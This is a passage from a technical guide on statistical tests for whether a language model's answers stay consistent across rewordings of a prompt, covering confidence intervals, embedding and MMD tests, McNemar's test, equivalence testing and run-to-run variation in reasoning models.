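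A confidence interval shows how large a difference between the phrasings the data still allow. Suppose the model answers yes to 7 of 10 repeats of each phrasing. The observed difference is zero and the p-value is 1, but a standard 95% interval (Newcombe's method) runs from −36 to +36 percentage points. If the model answers yes all ten times to each phrasing, the interval runs from −28 to +28 points, so the results are compatible with a model that always answers yes to one phrasing and 75% of the time to the other.

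To claim that the answers are consistent, the interval has to exclude every shift large enough to matter. With 70 yeses in 100 repeats of each phrasing, the interval runs from about −13 to +13 points. That rules out a reversal like model B's, but not a shift from 70% to 60%.

### Comparing free text with embeddings

Fisher's test and the chi-square test need answers that fall into categories. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a method for free text called distribution-based perturbation analysis. It has four steps:

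1. The tester collects k responses to the original prompt and k to the altered one.
2. The tester runs each response through an embedding model and calculates a similarity score for each pair of responses. One set of scores compares responses to the original prompt with each other, and the other compares them with responses to the altered prompt. With 20 responses to each prompt, the first set has 190 scores and the second has 400.
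3. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of scores is the effect size.
4. A permutation test gives the p-value. The tester shuffles the responses and recalculates the scores each time. Shuffling the scores themselves would be wrong, because scores that involve the same response are not independent.

Rauba and colleagues tested the method by adding a role such as "Act as a doctor" to a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to leave the responses unchanged and four other roles, including comedian and child, to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, no medical role had a significant effect, while the other roles had one in five of eight tests. Results were mixed for seven smaller models. Three medical roles significantly changed Gemma 2 9B's responses and none of the other roles did, while Llama 3.1 8B came close to the expected pattern. Rauba and colleagues conclude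 that smaller models are less robust, but no medical role had a significant effect on three of the seven.

These results depend on the embedding model. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002, which was used for the main GPT-3.5 results, but all four did with each of three other embedding models. An auditor's choice of embedding could therefore determine whether they conclude that telling a model to act as a doctor changes its responses. The roles of child and comedian had the largest effects with all three alternatives, so the ranking of large effects seems more reliable than the p-values.

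The result also depends on the distance measure used in the third step. In Rauba and colleagues' comparison, two roles were significant under Jensen-Shannon divergence, three under two other measures, and all eight under three versions of energy distance. They describe significance as fairly consistent across measures, but these results don't support that. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), which applies a similar method to single tokens, calls the distance measure a design choice. A tester should make that choice before seeing the results.

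The method can also miss a change because it never compares responses to the altered prompt with each other. Suppose every response is yes or no, and two responses have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the model is evenly split on the original prompt, about half of the pairs of responses to that prompt match. About half of the pairs with one response from each prompt also match, however the model answers the altered prompt. The method would therefore miss a change from 50% yes to 100% yes. Running the test again with the two prompts swapped would detect it.

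Even with a good embedding, a significant result may reflect a change in tone or length rather than in the model's position. The test can also miss a real change in position if the embedding places "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" close together. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant result means only that the test detected no change in the chosen similarity score.

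### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) includes the similarity within both sets of responses, so it does not have this blind spot for yes-or-no answers. It requires a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two responses are:

MMD = (average k within phrasing 1) + (average k within phrasing 2) − 2 × (average k across phrasings)

If k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, MMD equals Σ<sub>a</sub> (p<sub>1</sub>(a) − p<sub>2</sub>(a))², which is twice the excess disagreement. Other kernels extend the comparison to free text by giving partial credit for similar responses. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

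Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used MMD to check whether companies that host a language model serve the version its developer released. Their kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. They compared original models with versions that had compressed weights or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). With an average of ten responses to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, but power varied widely. The test detected 8-bit compression of Llama 3 8B 79% of the time but the same compression of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above the false-positive rate. They also tested 31 hosted versions of Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the released weights.

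The 77.4% power figure comes from about 250 responses on each side, so a tester should not expect the same power from ten repeats of a single question. A rewording may also have a larger or smaller effect than compression.

The kernel limits which differences the test can detect. Gao and colleagues prove that their kernel can miss some differences completely, because it reflects only how common each token is at each position. Suppose a model is asked whether cats make good pets and whether dogs do. Under one phrasing, it answers "yes, no" and "no, yes" equally often. Under another, it answers "yes, yes" and "no, no" equally often. Each position is "yes" half the time under both phrasings, so the MMD is zero, even though the two phrasings never produce the same pair of answers.

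For tests of belief, false alarms from changes in style are probably a bigger problem. One extra word at the start of a response shifts every later token, as it does with shared random noise, so the kernel scores nearly identical responses as very different. A kernel that counts only exact matches can in principle detect any difference, but it has little power in small samples because long responses almost never match exactly.

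It is usually better to extract the model's position from each response and then compare the positions with Fisher's test or a chi-square test. MMD and embeddings are more useful when the responses can't be reduced to a few categories, or when the tester wants to detect any change in the text.

### Using token probabilities directly

If a model answers with a single token and the software provides token probabilities, the tester can read the probability of yes under each phrasing instead of estimating it from repeats. If the probabilities are 62% and 58%, a few calls are enough to measure both, but detecting the difference from sampled answers with 80% power would take about 2,350 repeats of each phrasing.

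A few calls are better than one because the probabilities can differ slightly between identical requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) handles this variation with a permutation test that detects changes to a hosted model. The test averages each token's log probability over ten requests to each version and measures how far apart the averages are. It scored a randomly chosen changed model higher than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' method, and cost about a thousandth as much.

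The same test is less useful for comparing two phrasings, because almost any change to a prompt changes the probabilities by more than the numerical noise, so the result would nearly always be significant. The size of the gap between the two probabilities of "yes" is more informative.

Many services don't provide these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could get them from 23% of the working model endpoints on OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers, and only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. The tester also has to add up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes", and convert the results for any temperature other than 1. If the model explains its answer first, the tester has to count answers over repeated runs instead.

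## Testing many questions on a fixed budget

Detecting a shift from 70% to 50% yes between two phrasings of a question takes 93 repeats of each phrasing, or 93,000 calls for 500 questions. Two repeats of each phrasing would take 2,000 calls. That is often enough to show that wording changes some of the answers, but not to identify which ones.

A claim about the whole set may not hold for every question in it, because a complete reversal on one question in 500 adds only 0.2 percentage points to the average disagreement.

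### The rerun control

A rerun control compares the flip rate after rewording with the noise floor, which is the flip rate after rerunning the unchanged prompts.

Suppose a tester runs both phrasings of 500 yes-or-no questions twice and finds flip rates of 18% after rewording and 12% after rerunning, an excess of 6 points. For each question, the excess equals the squared shift in the probability of yes, so the root-mean-square shift is √0.06, or about 24 points.

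The four answers to a question are not independent pieces of evidence about the whole set, so the tester should calculate one excess per question and treat the questions as the independent units. With two repeats of each phrasing, that excess can only be 1, 0 or −0.5. These counts would produce the two flip rates:

| Answers to the two phrasings | Excess | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes twice to one, no twice to the other | 1 | 40 |
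| One yes and one no to each | −0.5 | 20 |
| One yes and one no to one phrasing, two matching answers to the other | 0 | 80 |
| The same answer all four times | 0 | 360 |

The negative value corrects for reversals that happen by chance. If wording has no effect on a question, a full reversal is half as likely as a split under both phrasings. The tester saw 20 double splits, so noise alone would probably produce about ten reversals, and the tester saw 40.

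The standard error, which measures the typical chance error in an estimate, is the standard deviation of the 500 values divided by √500, or 0.294/22.4 = 1.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from 3.4 to 8.6 points, which corresponds to a root-mean-square shift of 18 to 29 points. Treating the two flip rates as coming from separate sets of questions would give a larger standard error, 1.8 points, because it ignores the tendency of noisy questions to raise both rates. *Compared to What?* also uses pairing. It subtracts each case's baseline divergence from its divergence under the change being studied, then tests whether the average difference is above zero.

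The two rates need to come from the same questions. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked models with web search to recommend products such as customer-management (CRM) software. They measured the overlap between two lists of recommended brands as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 0.50 to 0.61 between reruns of the same prompt, depending on the model and its reasoning setting, and 0.29 between rewordings such as "best CRM" and "top CRM".

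The gap is large, but the reruns used 50 prompts and the rewordings came from a separate set of about 20. If the second set covers products with more competing brands, its lists would overlap less even without rewording. Jack and colleagues ran each reworded prompt 20 times, so their data could also provide a noise floor for those prompts. Some of their rewordings also ask for different things, such as a comparison of products instead of a recommendation. They work for a company in the market they study, which is another reason to want a baseline from the same prompts.

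### McNemar's test and the choice of seed

McNemar's test checks whether a rewording shifts answers toward yes or toward no. The tester takes one answer to each phrasing of every question and ignores the questions where the two answers agree. If the phrasings have the same average rate of yes, a change from yes to no is as likely as a change from no to yes. The exact p-value is the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed changes.

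Suppose 90 of the 500 answers change. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.002 if 60 go from yes to no and 30 from no to yes, but a p-value of 1 if 45 go each way. The test therefore detects a general phrasing effect but misses question-by-phrasing interactions that cancel out. The excess disagreement includes both, because the average squared shift equals the square of the average shift plus the variance of the shifts. If the rewording in the earlier example lowered the yes rate by 5 points overall, that general effect would account for only 0.25 of the 6 points of excess.

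With one run per phrasing, the result also depends on the seed. The p-value allows for sampling noise, so false positives stay at about 5%, but a real effect may be significant with one seed and not with another. For example, in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) compared two methods on Qwen3.5-27B, running each with three seeds. They used 1,162 questions from Corr2Cause, a benchmark that asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. One method gave the model detailed instructions and asked for an answer. The other, Structured Thinking, had it first write down a graph of the causal relations. The two methods are not equivalent phrasings, but the same statistics apply.

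| Seed | Only Structured Thinking correct | Only baseline correct | Gain in accuracy | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 60 | 19 | 3.5 points | 0.000004 |
| 52 | 32 | 22 | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 62 | 49 | 21 | 2.4 points | 0.001 |

A researcher who had used only seed 52 would have found no significant difference. Fixing that seed in advance would not have made the result more representative.

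The reruns also allow a rough rerun control. Across the three seeds, the baseline's answer changed on 111 questions and Structured Thinking's on 48. When a yes-or-no answer changes across three runs, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so two runs of the baseline disagreed on 74 questions on average, and two runs of Structured Thinking on 32. The average of these, 53 questions, is the noise floor. The two methods disagreed with each other on an average of 68 questions, which is only about 15 above the noise floor, or 1.3% of the total. Most of the disagreements between the methods could be sampling noise, but they favor Structured Thinking strongly enough for two of the three McNemar tests to detect a difference.

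Adding up the three seeds gives 141 questions to 62, but a McNemar test on those totals would count each question three times. A better method is to average the repeats for each question first. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) do this in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* to compare a model before and after it edited its own weights. Each version answered each of 490 problems eight times. They averaged the difference within each problem and calculated the standard error from the 490 averages.

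### Related questions and error bars

Much of the current advice on error bars for language model tests comes from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). It makes five recommendations:

1. Report a standard error with every average score.
2. Adjust it when questions come in related groups.
3. Reduce noise by repeating questions or by using token probabilities.
4. Compare models on the differences between their scores for each question.
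5. Calculate before the test how small a difference it can detect.

All five also apply to comparisons between phrasings.

The second matters when several questions share a text or a topic, because a wording that affects one of them may affect the rest. If d<sub>i</sub> is the excess for question i, d̄ is the average and n is the number of questions, the clustered standard error is

SE = (1/n) √( Σ<sub>c</sub> ( Σ<sub>i in c</sub> (d<sub>i</sub> − d̄) )² )

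The inner sum adds the deviations within one group, or cluster, before squaring, so deviations in the same direction make the squared sum larger. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for scores of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger. If the 500 questions in the earlier example covered 100 topics with five questions each, and the excesses within a topic had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would rise from 1.3 to about 1.8 points.

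A bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. The tester draws 500 questions at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the excess. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each question must keep all its answers, because redrawing the answers too would often pair an answer with a copy of itself and make the noise floor too low. If questions are related, the tester draws whole clusters of them. Jack and colleagues did this to calculate an interval of 0.22 to 0.36 for their overlap of 0.29.

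Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, and Wang shows that its results nearly match those of the direct formula and the sign test, which is the same calculation as McNemar's test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual intervals, which assume normally distributed averages, tend to understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. In the earlier example, only 60 of the 500 questions had a nonzero excess. A set of 50 would have about six, which is too few for a normal approximation.

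An interval also covers only the sources of variation that the tester includes. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, bases its intervals on reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing added variation from the choice of tasks and from the software that connects the model to them, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

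### Finding the questions that changed

Testing each question separately to find which answers depend on wording can produce false positives. If wording had no effect, 500 tests at the 5% level would still produce about 25 significant results, or fewer with Fisher's exact test.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0001 for 500 questions. Fisher's test needs at least nine repeats of each phrasing to reach that threshold, even for a complete reversal, so the study would need at least 9,000 calls. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results rather than the chance of having any. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most its rank × 0.05/500. That result and all those before it count as significant. For 60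 results to count, the 60th p-value must be at most 0.006.

Testing in two stages takes fewer calls. In the rerun example, the tester could take the 40 questions with full reversals and run each phrasing ten more times, for 800 extra calls. The second test should count only the new answers, because the tester chose these questions for looking inconsistent the first time. The tester also has to correct the threshold, but for 40 tests instead of 500.

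The first stage misses many real phrasing effects, though. One mix of questions that would produce the counts in the example, on average, is:

- 330 with the same settled answer under both phrasings
- 80 evenly split under both
- 80 evenly split under one and settled under the other
- 10 with opposite settled answers

Wording affects the 90 questions in the last two groups. The screen would flag only about 30 of them, plus about ten from the second group whose answers reversed by chance.

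### Dividing the calls

Suppose the aim is to estimate an average, such as a model's overall rate of yes. A study with N questions, V phrasings and R repeats makes C = N × V × R calls. Replacing N with C/(VR) in the earlier formula for the variance of an average gives

σ²<sub>q</sub> × VR/C + σ²<sub>j</sub>/V + σ²<sub>qj</sub> × R/C + σ²<sub>e</sub>/C

where the four variances belong to questions, the general phrasing effect, the question-by-phrasing interaction and repeats. The last term depends only on the total number of calls, so sampling noise averages out equally well however the tester divides them. Extra repeats make the first and third terms larger because they leave fewer calls for new questions. The best number of repeats for an average is therefore one.

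More phrasings also raise the first term but reduce the second. With one repeat, the two balance when

V = √(C × σ²<sub>j</sub>/σ²<sub>q</sub>)

With 2,000 calls, a question variance of 0.10 and a general phrasing variance of 0.002, the formula gives about 333 questions, each asked in six phrasings. If the interaction and the repeats each have a variance of 0.05, the standard error is 2.6 points. Spending all the calls on 2,000 questions in one phrasing would give 4.6 points, because adding questions does not average out the effect of a single wording. Messing shows the same problem with language models that judged pairs of chatbot responses. With one judge and one prompt, 95% intervals had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons. At 2,000, they had narrowed around the result for that judge and prompt, and they contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

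Testers often have a limited number of questions. Once they have used them all, adding equivalent phrasings is usually better for estimating an average than adding repeats. An extra phrasing reduces the last three terms of the original formula, while an extra repeat reduces only sampling noise.

Messing tested this on 200 general-knowledge questions by comparing three ways to use the same number of calls. One was to ask each question three times in the same phrasing, and another was to ask each question once. The third was guided by variance estimates from a 30-question pilot, with calls going first to the other 170 questions and then to new phrasings. Repeating each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the guided strategy at every budget. Asking each question once stopped improving when the questions ran out, and at large budgets its error was about twice that of the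 guided strategy. Phrasing's small share of the variance mattered more once there were no new questions to add.

Adding prompts, judges and repeats brings quickly diminishing returns. On Messing's safety benchmark, going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

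Repeats are more useful when the tester compares two conditions and cannot add questions. For a difference δ between two average scores, Miller gives the number of questions needed as

n = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ²<sub>A</sub>/K<sub>A</sub> + σ²<sub>B</sub>/K<sub>B</sub>) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance of the true differences between questions, σ²<sub>A</sub> and σ²<sub>B</sub> are the sampling noise variances, and K<sub>A</sub> and K<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of repeats. For 80% power at the 5% level, the first factor is (1.960 + 0.842)². In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one repeat to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5. Using the same number of calls to ask 1,980 different questions once each would lower it to about 4.

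Repeats help more when sampling noise is large relative to ω². Wang calls these prediction noise and data noise, and measured both for many pairs of models. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger, so averaging repeated answers can add a lot of power. In one comparison of two training runs of a coding model on 500 tasks, the difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Averaging each task over five successive versions of the models raised it to 3.5. Wang measured only right-or-wrong scores and did not adjust for clusters. The difference between two phrasings given to one model probably varies less from question to question than the difference between two models, which would make averaging even more useful.

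Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for asking each question several times. Miller points out that if a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, greedy decoding removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. More repeats can reduce sampling noise but not the variance between questions.

A rerun control needs at least two repeats of each phrasing, and two is often close to the best number. For the mix of questions above, 2,000 calls give a standard error of 1.3 points with either two repeats of 500 questions or three repeats of 333, and 1.8 points with ten repeats of 100. More repeats of fewer questions work better if the model is noisy on every question. If it answered yes 70% of the time to every question under both phrasings, the standard error would be 1.6 points with two repeats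 of 500 questions and 0.6 with ten repeats of 100. A small pilot with five or ten repeats of a few dozen questions can show which case better matches the model being tested.

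## Real differences that are too small to matter

Almost any change to a prompt changes the token probabilities slightly, so a test of exact equality will detect a difference for nearly every rewording if the tester runs enough repeats. Bellibatlu and colleagues write that, for their own benchmark, the hypothesis that rewording has no effect at all was "false before any data are collected", and that rejecting it mainly shows that the sample was large. The tester still has to find out whether the difference is large enough to matter.

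Acharyya and colleagues' main example is such a case, the question about R. A. Fisher with and without full stops after his initials. In one printed version, "great" is also changed to "a great man". They compared the two versions 100 times at each of several sample sizes. With many repeats, the p-values fell far below those from comparing the first version with itself. The largest sample had 168,700 repeats of each version and gave yes rates of 87.0% and 94.8%. A sample of that size has 80% power to detect a shift of about 0.3 percentage points.

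### Testing against a set of phrasings

Acharyya and colleagues' remedy is to compare the new phrasing with a whole set of phrasings that the user regards as equivalent. The null hypothesis is that the new phrasing's yes rate lies within the range of rates found in the set. Statisticians call this a composite null, because it allows many values instead of one. The test has five steps:

1. The user defines the set. For the Fisher question, it combined different titles and forms of the name with "was a" or "worked as a" and "statistician" or "biostatistician".
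2. A pilot runs 20 phrasings from the set 50 times each, to estimate the lowest and highest yes rates, a and b.
3. An algorithm uses that range, the budget and the acceptable false-positive rate α to choose a number of phrasings m, a number of repeats r and a threshold ε.
4. The tester draws m phrasings from the set and runs each of them, and the new phrasing, r times.
5. The tester finds the smallest gap between the new phrasing's observed yes rate p̂′ and any of the others, and rejects the null hypothesis if it is larger than ε:

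T = min<sub>j</sub> |p̂<sub>j</sub> − p̂′|

The threshold comes from a simple argument. Suppose the yes rates in the set are spread evenly between a and b, and the new phrasing's rate also lies in that range. A phrasing drawn at random then has a rate within ε of it with probability at least ε/(b − a). A false positive requires all m phrasings to miss, so the tester needs

(1 − ε/(b − a))<sup>m</sup> ≤ α

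With rates from 40% to 60%, a threshold of 4 points and α = 10%, that takes 11 phrasings. With a threshold of 2 points, it takes 22.

This would be enough if the tester knew every rate exactly. Estimating the rates adds a term of 2m/√r to the bound, and keeping that term below 10% for 11 phrasings takes 48,400 repeats of each. Acharyya and colleagues prove that as the budget grows, the false-positive rate stays within its limit and the power approaches 100%, if the threshold shrinks and r grows faster than m². In their simulations, which used budgets of 1 million to 100 million responses, the error rates stayed within the bounds, though the bounds were loose for small thresholds.

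They then returned to the Fisher question, running about 72 prompts 333,333 times each at a temperature of 1.9. This took 100 hours on one GPU and cost about $200. The new test rejected the change in punctuation far less often than a test of exact equality would. It had high power to detect a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", and it could detect "geneticist" with a larger budget.

In one run with a budget of 5 million responses, the pilot put the range at 89.8% to 100%, and the algorithm chose 26 phrasings, 192,307 repeats and a threshold of 8.5 points. That threshold is larger than the 7.8-point shift that motivated the test. The guarantee also doesn't quite hold for this run, because the theorem's bound on the false-positive rate, 2m/√r, is 12% and the target was 10%. The printed algorithm uses 2m/r instead. The true rate is probably much lower, because the bound is loose. A tester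 who doesn't need a formal guarantee could run the same 27 phrasings 300 times each, about 8,100 calls, and estimate each rate near 90% with a standard error of 1.7 points.

The method also handles only yes-or-no answers, and its theory assumes evenly spread rates, which the observed rates in the Fisher set were not. In a side experiment with free-text answers from a small Gemma model, a test of exact equality still rejected equality too often for the change in punctuation. Acharyya and colleagues leave that case to future work.

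Power also falls as the tester draws more phrasings without adding repeats, because at least one of their estimates is more likely to land near the new phrasing's estimate by chance. Suppose a new phrasing gets 7 yeses in 10 repeats and every phrasing in the set has a true rate of 90%. Each phrasing in the set then has a 7% chance of getting 7 or fewer yeses in 10 repeats. With 20 phrasings, there is a 77% chance that at least one will.

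### When the baseline excuses the inconsistency

A more basic problem with using the composite null to test belief is that it can miss a contradiction within the set of phrasings. Model B always answers yes to "Is a virus alive?" and no to "Are viruses living things?" If both phrasings are in the set, the test would not reject a third phrasing that always gets a yes, since it matches the first exactly, or one that always gets a no, since it matches the second.

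Acharyya and colleagues call the effect of the full stops operationally insignificant because the change in wording is trivial. They do not argue that the effect is small, and the share of noes fell by more than half, from 13% to 5.2%. In a test for stable belief, an effect matters more when the change in wording is trivial, because the less a rewording adds, the less it justifies a different answer.

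*Compared to What?* also uses paraphrases as its baseline, which is justified for testing whether a model is especially sensitive to a patient's gender. Swapping the gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. The similar rates are a good reason to doubt that the model is especially sensitive to gender. But a researcher who wants to know whether the model has settled answers to these questions still has to explain the 14.1%, after subtracting any sampling noise. The baseline also rises with the amount of rewriting. On one medical task, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 6% of the time when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens and 14% of the time when they altered 60%, so a baseline of heavier paraphrases would make more inconsistency look normal.

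A belief test can still use the set of phrasings, but its results should include how widely the yes rates vary across them. The pilot in the Fisher experiment is too small to measure that variation. If all 20 phrasings had a true yes rate of 95%, sampling noise alone would produce an apparent range of about 11 points with 50 repeats of each.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test checks whether the difference between a model's answers to two phrasings is too small to matter, whatever caused it. The tester chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and the null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, traces the idea to a 1954 proposal by Hodges and Lehmann. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), one for whether the difference is below the margin and one for whether it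 is above minus the margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the tester can call the phrasings equivalent within that margin.

Suppose a tester sets a margin of 10 points and asks a model "Is a tomato a fruit?" and "Are tomatoes fruits?" 500 times each. The model answers yes 465 times (93%) to the first and 445 times (89%) to the second. The difference is 4 points, with a standard error of

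√(0.93 × 0.07/500 + 0.89 × 0.11/500) = 1.8 points

The observed difference is 6 points below the upper limit, or 3.3 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0004. It is 14 points above the lower limit, which gives a much smaller p-value. Both tests succeed, so the phrasings are equivalent within 10 points. An ordinary chi-square test on the same answers gives a p-value of 0.027. These results are compatible because the shift is probably real and probably smaller than 10 points. With a margin of 5 points, the upper test would have a p-value of 0.29, and the tester could not claim equivalence.

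Equivalence tests need many repeats. If the true yes rate is 70% under both phrasings, reaching 80% power takes about 360 repeats of each phrasing with a margin of 10 percentage points, and about 1,440 with a margin of 5.

*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, reports the same combination of results as the tomato example. McNemar's test found a difference in accuracy between the two languages for four of the 12 models that scored above the floor, but none of the four differences exceeded 4.8 points. All 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. The equivalence test compares average accuracy, so a model could solve different puzzles in each language and still pass. To test consistency across many questions, the tester should set the margin on the excess disagreement instead of the average yes rate.

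TOST at the 5% level succeeds exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. For the tomato questions, that interval runs from 1.0 to 7.0 points. Reporting the interval lets readers apply their own margins. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, so many that even negligible effects were expected to be significant. It therefore reports the tightest margin that its data support. For the tomato questions, that margin would be 7.0 points.

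Such a figure rules out larger effects but doesn't show that smaller ones are negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls its margins "exclusion bounds" for this reason. One of its replications, with a sample of 33, could exclude only effects above 0.427 standard deviations. The paper advises treating a bound that wide as inconclusive.

An effect size is harder to use without an interval. Rauba and colleagues report effect sizes beside their p-values, but without intervals. In their role-playing test on GPT-4, the medical roles that had no significant effect still scored 0.20 to 0.25, and the comedian role scored 0.32. Small samples inflate the divergence they use as the effect size, so a reader can't tell how much of a score of 0.20 reflects a real difference.

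### Choosing a margin

The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise it is easy to pick one that gives the desired answer. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) shows that small changes in the margin greatly changed the share of comparisons that counted as equivalent.

Researchers have justified margins in several ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points to test whether eight models with similar results are equivalent, because those models differed from a second group by 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points. Human disagreement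 is a sensible reference for quality ratings, but the standard deviation is a poor one for repeated yes-or-no answers because it gives noisier models a wider margin. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations would be 6 points for a model that answers yes 90% of the time and 10 points for one that is evenly split.

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat excess disagreement below 2 points as unimportant. This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because excess disagreement is a squared difference. For yes-or-no verdicts, 2 points corresponds to a typical shift of 14 points in the probability of yes. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, they found that the excess disagreement from rewording exceeded the threshold for coherence and factual accuracy. The average was also above 2 points for the other two tasks, but those estimates were too uncertain to establish that the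 threshold was exceeded. This isn't evidence that the effect of rewording on those tasks is too small to matter, and the researchers don't claim it is. They also acknowledge that they set the threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

An effect can be negligible on one scale and substantial on another. When *Compared to What?* swapped the gender in short biographies, Qwen3-32B's choice between "professor" and "nurse" changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. However, changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. That would reduce a 99% probability only to 98.4%, but a 50% probability to 38%.

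Temperature changes the size of a shift too. If the original Fisher comparison also ran at a temperature of 1.9 and the model answered with a single token, the yes rates at 1 would be about 97.4% and 99.6%, about 2 points apart.

For belief, a natural criterion is whether the majority answer changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Yagubyan that repeated each evaluation 50 times and found that, for two judges from one provider, switching between equivalent prompt templates changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. Used alone, this criterion has the same weakness as greedy decoding, because a move from 55% to 45% yes changes the majority answer but a much larger move from 95% to 55% does not.

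A stricter rule would require the same answer to have a high probability under every phrasing, say at least 80%. Two phrasings that meet this standard can differ by at most 20 points in their yes rates, and their answers can disagree at most 32% of the time. The 80% threshold is a judgment about how reliable a settled answer should be, and a tester has to defend it and state the sampling temperature.

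This rule also takes far fewer calls than an equivalence test when the model's answers are nearly unanimous. A model with a true yes rate of 80% would answer yes 14 times in a row only 4.4% of the time, so 14 yeses in 14 repeats of each phrasing are enough to meet the standard at the 5% level. With 30 repeats of each, the model can still pass with as many as two answers other than yes per phrasing. The tester doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because every phrasing has to pass.

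## Run-to-run variation in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a text called a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, before it gives its answer. When the model samples these tokens, two repeats of a prompt almost never produce the same chain, though they may reach the same answer. Repeating the prompt measures the noise floor as it does for any other model, but token probabilities and greedy decoding are much less informative.

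### Adding up the chains

If c stands for a chain and a for an answer, the probability of the answer is

P(a) = Σ<sub>c</sub> P(c) × P(a | c)

where P(c) is the probability of the chain and P(a | c) is the probability that the model gives answer a after writing it. Nobody can list all the chains, but a toy example can group them by how they begin. Suppose a tester asks a model "Is cereal a soup?"

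| How the chain begins | Probability | Probability of "yes" at the end |
|---|---|---|
| With a definition of soup | 45% | 99% |
| With how cooks make soup | 35% | 2% |
| With how people use the word | 20% | 1% |

The probability of yes is 0.45 × 0.99 + 0.35 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.01, or 45%, so two runs disagree about half the time. But the model gives its preferred answer with at least 98% probability at the end of any one chain. A tester who ran the prompt once and read the probability of the final token would think the model was almost certain.

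By the law of total variance, the choice of chain accounts for 95% of the variance in the answers, and the last token accounts for the other 5%. Averaging the final token probabilities over many chains is therefore only slightly more precise than counting the answers, so it saves few repeats here.

A phrasing effect can also come entirely from the choice of chain. Suppose "Does a bowl of cereal count as soup?" leads to the three openings 25%, 50% and 25% of the time. The probability of yes then falls to 26%, although the model is just as likely as before to say yes after each opening. A tester who pasted the same finished chain after both phrasings would find no difference.

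### Early branching

In this example, the first few words of the chain almost entirely determine the answer. A tester can check for this by keeping the start of a chain and resampling the rest. Fresh runs of the cereal question disagree 50% of the time, but continuations of the same opening disagree only about 3% of the time. If continuations still disagree often after most of the chain is fixed, the later steps affect the answer.

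*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) used a similar method to study whether four reasoning models refuse or comply with requests. It sampled eight chains for each prompt and cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. It concluded that thinking mostly completes a decision already evident early in the chain.

That result is compatible with early branching, but the prompt may have settled the decision before the chain began. Repeated runs can distinguish the two explanations. If the prompt settles the decision, all eight chains should end the same way, whereas early branching would make chains with different openings end differently. Refusals may also be a special case, since the answer to a problem that requires calculation could stay undecided for longer.

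### The greedy chain and fixed temperatures

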